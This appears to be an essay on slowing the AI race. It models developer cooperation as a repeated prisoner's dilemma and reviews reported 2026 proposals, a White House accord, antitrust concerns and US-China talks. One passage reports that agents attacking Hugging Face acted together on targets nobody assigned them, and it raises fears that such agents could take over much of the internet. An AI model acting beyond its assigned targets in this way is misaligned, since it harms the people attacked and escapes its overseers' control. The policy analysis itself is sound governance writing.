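Suppose A and B play the same game in every period. Each earns 3 when both are cautious and 1 when both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each is cautious until it discovers that the other has raced, and from then on it always races. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to a payoff in the next period relative to one now. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff counts 90 per cent as much when it is one period away and 81 per cent as much when it is two periods away. A developer may discount the future because it is impatient or because the game might end before the payoff arrives.

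If B needs *k* periods to discover A's cheating, A earns 5 instead of 3 in each of those periods and 1 instead of 3 in every later one. The gain and the loss are both 2 per period, so A benefits from cheating only if the first *k* periods carry more weight than all the later ones. The first *k* periods carry a share of 1 − *d*^*k* of the total weight, and the later ones carry *d*^*k*. A therefore has no reason to cheat if *d*^*k* is at least 0.5. When *d* is 0.9, *d*^*k* is 0.53 for six periods and 0.48 for seven, so A has reason to cheat only if discovery takes seven periods or more.

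| Weight on the next period (*d*) | Longest delay in discovery that caution survives |
|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 68 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.7 | 1 period |

Slow inspections are enough for patient rivals, but impatient ones need almost immediate proof. Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms. If they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting cheating in each period, and a report ends the agreement, even two honest developers will probably be racing within 14 periods. With a milder penalty, such as racing for a few periods and then trying again, the agreement would survive more mistakes but deter cheating less.

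Rapid progress makes the condition harder to meet. If a period is a month and AI starts to advance three times as fast, each month counts for as much as three did before. The monthly weight then falls from 0.9 to 0.73, and the longest tolerable delay falls from six months to two. If a cheater could win the whole race before anyone noticed, later punishment would not deter it. Cooperation also breaks down if everyone knows when the race will end, because nobody has a reason to be cautious in the last period, so nobody has one in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

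An agreement also becomes more fragile as more parties join. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of being patient enough to keep its word, the chance that all of them are is 90 per cent with two parties, 74 per cent with six and 36 per cent with twenty.

The parties may also gain unequal amounts from an agreement. A developer that is behind might value mutual caution at 2 instead of 3, since the agreement preserves its rival's lead. It then gains 3 per period by cheating and loses only 1 per period after discovery, so it will keep the agreement only if *d*^*k* is at least 0.75. If *d* is 0.9, its rival must be able to discover cheating within two periods. A deal that favours the leader therefore needs either faster inspections than an equal deal or compensation for the follower.

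### Is AI harder to control than weapons?

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons. Dasdan sets out five conditions under which a collective action problem resists the usual solutions. Four describe a prisoner's dilemma with two or more players, and the fifth is that severe obstacles prevent anyone from enforcing restraint. Removing any one condition can solve the problem.

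Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. A problem in which nobody can enforce restraint will be hard to solve by enforcement, and the theorem can't show that AI is such a problem. Dasdan counts bank runs among the cases that meet all five conditions, but they fit poorly, because a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. A bank run is closer to an assurance game. If AI developers are in the same position, reliable information about their rivals could be enough for them to hold back.

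Dasdan's comparison of AI with arms control is more useful. He compares the two on eight points and finds AI worse placed on each. The points include how easily states can verify an agreement, how hard it is for newcomers to enter, whether states can separate civilian from military uses, and whether other weapons could do the same job. Two treaties show how much verification can matter.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of land-based missiles. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other. Both still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have brought little advantage. The agreement worked well during the factory inspections, which ended in 2001 as the treaty provided. The United States later accused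 Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. With the payoffs used above, if cheating took 17 years to confirm, only a government that gave each year more than 96 per cent of the weight of the year before would be deterred.

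Dasdan treats biological weapons as a success of arms control, which is generous given this history, but the contrast between the treaties supports his emphasis on verification. AI resembles both kinds of weapon in some ways. Large data centres use so much power and land that satellites can find them, and inspectors could count the chips inside. But a new training method may fit on a memory stick, and inspectors can't tell from a count of chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. A limit on the largest training runs might therefore be about as easy to check as a ban on missiles, while a limit on research would be harder to check, more like a ban on biological weapons.

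Dasdan also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But countries at war have unusually strong reasons to reject limits, so this is weak evidence of how rivals would behave in peacetime.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted government support for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that this would involve ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The repeated game also requires both, since a company that slows down first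 and can't see what the others are doing risks ending up with 0.

The hack of Hugging Face earlier that month had made the subject urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, comparing the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to control its pace to give society time to strengthen its defences.

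The US government could already hold back individual models. Fortune reported that the government had spent two months restricting some frontier systems and selectively releasing others, with few published rules. It also reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Companies can't plan for such unpredictable restrictions or tell whether the same ones will apply to everyone.

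In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought researchers could now use the extra time well, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones.

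His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

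Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator who sees training as it happens could discover a broken promise in days instead of months. The evaluator could also tell a rival that the company had kept its word without revealing how its models work. But evaluators can check only the projects they know about, and the arrangement reassures rivals only if the evaluators are free to tell them about a breach.

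Altman agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. It was easy for all of them to agree in public, since none had yet accepted a limit that would mean losing customers or a lead.

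### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Within days, the proposal to coordinate led to an antitrust suit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the case against the four companies on 21 September (SpaceXAI is another name for Musk's xAI). The plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, and publicly supporting an idea does not by itself prove an agreement.

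Companies had worried for some time that working with competitors could bring regulators' scrutiny. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern inside AI laboratories and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

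Competition law treats agreements between rivals to slow down as suspect, and for good reason. Suppose three companies agree to postpone their next models by six months. Each keeps selling its current model, saves the cost of a training run and doesn't have to worry that the others will release something better. Customers pay the same for an older product. Companies with no interest in safety would have reason to make the same agreement, so a court couldn't tell from the delay alone whether the motive was safety or profit. Evidence that the companies had used the time and money for safety work would help.

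The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four designs. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could also let one auditor test all their models and agree to pause if any model failed. Finally, the law could require tests, and a pause whenever the tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Direct agreements between competitors are the most exposed to a lawsuit. A legal requirement largely avoids this risk, because each company is obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

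Some opponents of monopoly reject changing competition law for AI companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and want safety talks to take a different form. A broad exemption could let the largest companies discuss prices, customers and new competitors along with safety. A narrower one could cover only shared test results and safety standards, with officials present and minutes published, but it would give less protection to an agreement on pace, which is the part Amodei considers legally difficult.

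### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

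Each signatory promised four layers of checks. It would monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers from hacking and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, an independent auditor would assess it, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies would also meet regularly to develop standards. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories as accepting that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

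Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervising it (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). The signatories also did not agree on who would do the audits or exactly what an auditor must test.

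The accord does little to help companies cooperate in the repeated game. No company promised to hold back, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race. The auditors and the internal team report to the company's own board, and a rival might never learn what they found. Companies would therefore still need about as long to discover that a competitor was cheating.

The Joint Commitment may still be worth having. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Banks and public companies already rely on independent audits, and an auditor that keeps up with the technology can notice a new danger before a legislature can write a rule about it. A public promise can also carry some legal weight, since the US Federal Trade Commission can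 act against companies that deceive consumers.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, but they will find it much harder to judge the audit unless its findings are published.

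### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had delayed its own next model. The law would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow the development of the most powerful models. Amodei still regarded a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable.

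UA.News describes how these limits might work. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous, and could bar companies from training or using models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. After completing a significantly more powerful model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that wait.

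The waiting period would slow companies more as AI became better at research. Suppose a company could build its next model in four months with the help of its newest model, or in six with the help of the previous one. If it has to wait three months before using the newest model, it does half the work in that time and the rest in two months, for a total of five months instead of four. Now suppose the job would take only one month with the newest model and four with the previous one. The company does three quarters of the work during the wait and the rest in about a week, for a total of about three and a quarter months instead of one. The rule slows ordinary progress only a little but prevents a very fast cycle of self-improvement, if the company keeps its newest model out of that work. Amodei allows exceptions for safety research, and someone would have to decide which research counts.

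Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible ceiling on how far AI may surpass people. A company could move to a higher level of capability only after showing that it had dealt with the risks of that level, starting with the risk that people can't see or understand what a model is doing. OpenAI also wants common safety rules for the whole industry, because otherwise careful companies lose out to careless ones.

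A ceiling needs a measurement, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. One reason is that they cut text into pieces of different lengths. If two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 50, a perplexity of 10 for the first corresponds to 100 for the second. Companies could agree on a common calculation. A harder problem is that training by trial and reward can make a model a far better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text.

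The two proposals differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give a regulator power over every frontier company. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Fines could change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but a shared standard without a penalty would help mainly in an assurance game.

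Anthropic's delay shows how little outsiders can currently check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the critic accepts that the company did postpone something. Securities law therefore provides weak verification, although it was not designed for AI and does not apply in the same way to a private company or a secret government project.

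### Slowing down without losing to China

Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, and at the signing of the accord he described AI as a race with a winner and a loser but probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he is right, American restraint could give China a permanent advantage. The same belief makes an agreement harder to keep, because a government that expects the winner to take everything gives little weight to what happens after it loses.

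How much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone depends on its lead. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before. The Chinese companies would catch up after 18 months, at a level the Americans would otherwise have reached after nine. The slowdown would therefore gain nine months, the size of the lead. Whenever they slow down, and by however much, the Americans can't delay a given level of capability by more than their lead without falling behind.

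In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, longer than most of the leads he describes. He proposes, in part, to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that its companies progress more slowly. Chinese companies might also slow down if they rely on copying American models. Neither effect is certain to provide enough time.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the plan falls well short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and therefore probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up part of the lead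 that gives the United States its bargaining power, so its value depends on China responding quickly.

China may see little to gain from the proposed terms. Alberto reports that the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's first proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back Chinese AI. A country that is behind, and faces export controls from the same rival that proposes mutual restraint, resembles the developer that values the agreement at only 2. American negotiators might have to offer China easier access to chips for uses that inspectors could check, but this would reduce the lead that makes many Americans willing to slow down at all.

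After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether officials had met by early December. An incident channel doesn't limit what the United States or China builds, but it could make a flash war less likely by stopping one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack.

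### Do the leaders want rules for their own benefit?

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it wants rules to hurt its competitors. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, which gave both his critics and his supporters new material. According to UA.News, one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

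Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord, although he argued in 2025 that companies make AI safer by developing it in the open than by working behind closed doors and asking for trust. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing developers and would lose sales if they all slowed down, but Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restrictions would leave fewer outsiders looking for flaws.

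Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on what it requires. An audit and a team of evaluators might cost $20 million a year, which is 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. That would favour large companies unless the government covered the cost or exempted companies far from the frontier. A ban on using the newest model for research has nearly the opposite effect, because it most hinders the company with the best model. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, says regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and largely distrusts the industry.

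A more basic objection is that leading companies speed up the race by setting a good example. Amodei hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers, and says this works best if Anthropic is ahead. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution, and that the added caution isn't worth the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

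### Everyone the agreements leave out

Six companies signed the accord, and Amodei's law would apply to companies at the frontier. Developers of open-weight models are only months behind, and many of them are in other countries. If the leading companies slow down while these developers continue, a dangerous capability may appear later but could then become available to everyone almost immediately. In that case, the slowdown would shorten the adaptation buffer. Defenders would benefit only if they used the extra time before the capability appeared to prepare for a danger that no model had yet demonstrated.

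Rules for developers also do little to change the competition between users of AI. If a model arrived a year later, a law firm would have the same reason to replace its trainees with it, though it would have more time to adjust.

Users would also find it much harder than developers to reach an agreement. Dasdan mentions research by Elinor Ostrom showing that communities can manage shared resources when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can watch one another and penalties increase with each offence. Frontier developers within one country come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but AI users are very far from meeting them.

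But users don't have to reach an agreement, because a law can bind all of them within a country. Annual working hours in industrialised countries, for example, fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, mostly before the 1970s, even though firms kept competing. Dasdan argues that competition pushes firms to use higher productivity to produce more instead of letting people work less, but he also cites research that attributes much of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. A government could similarly require every law firm to train juniors or every hospital to keep a manual alternative to its AI. All domestic competitors would bear the cost at once, although firms that sell abroad would still face rivals without the same duty.
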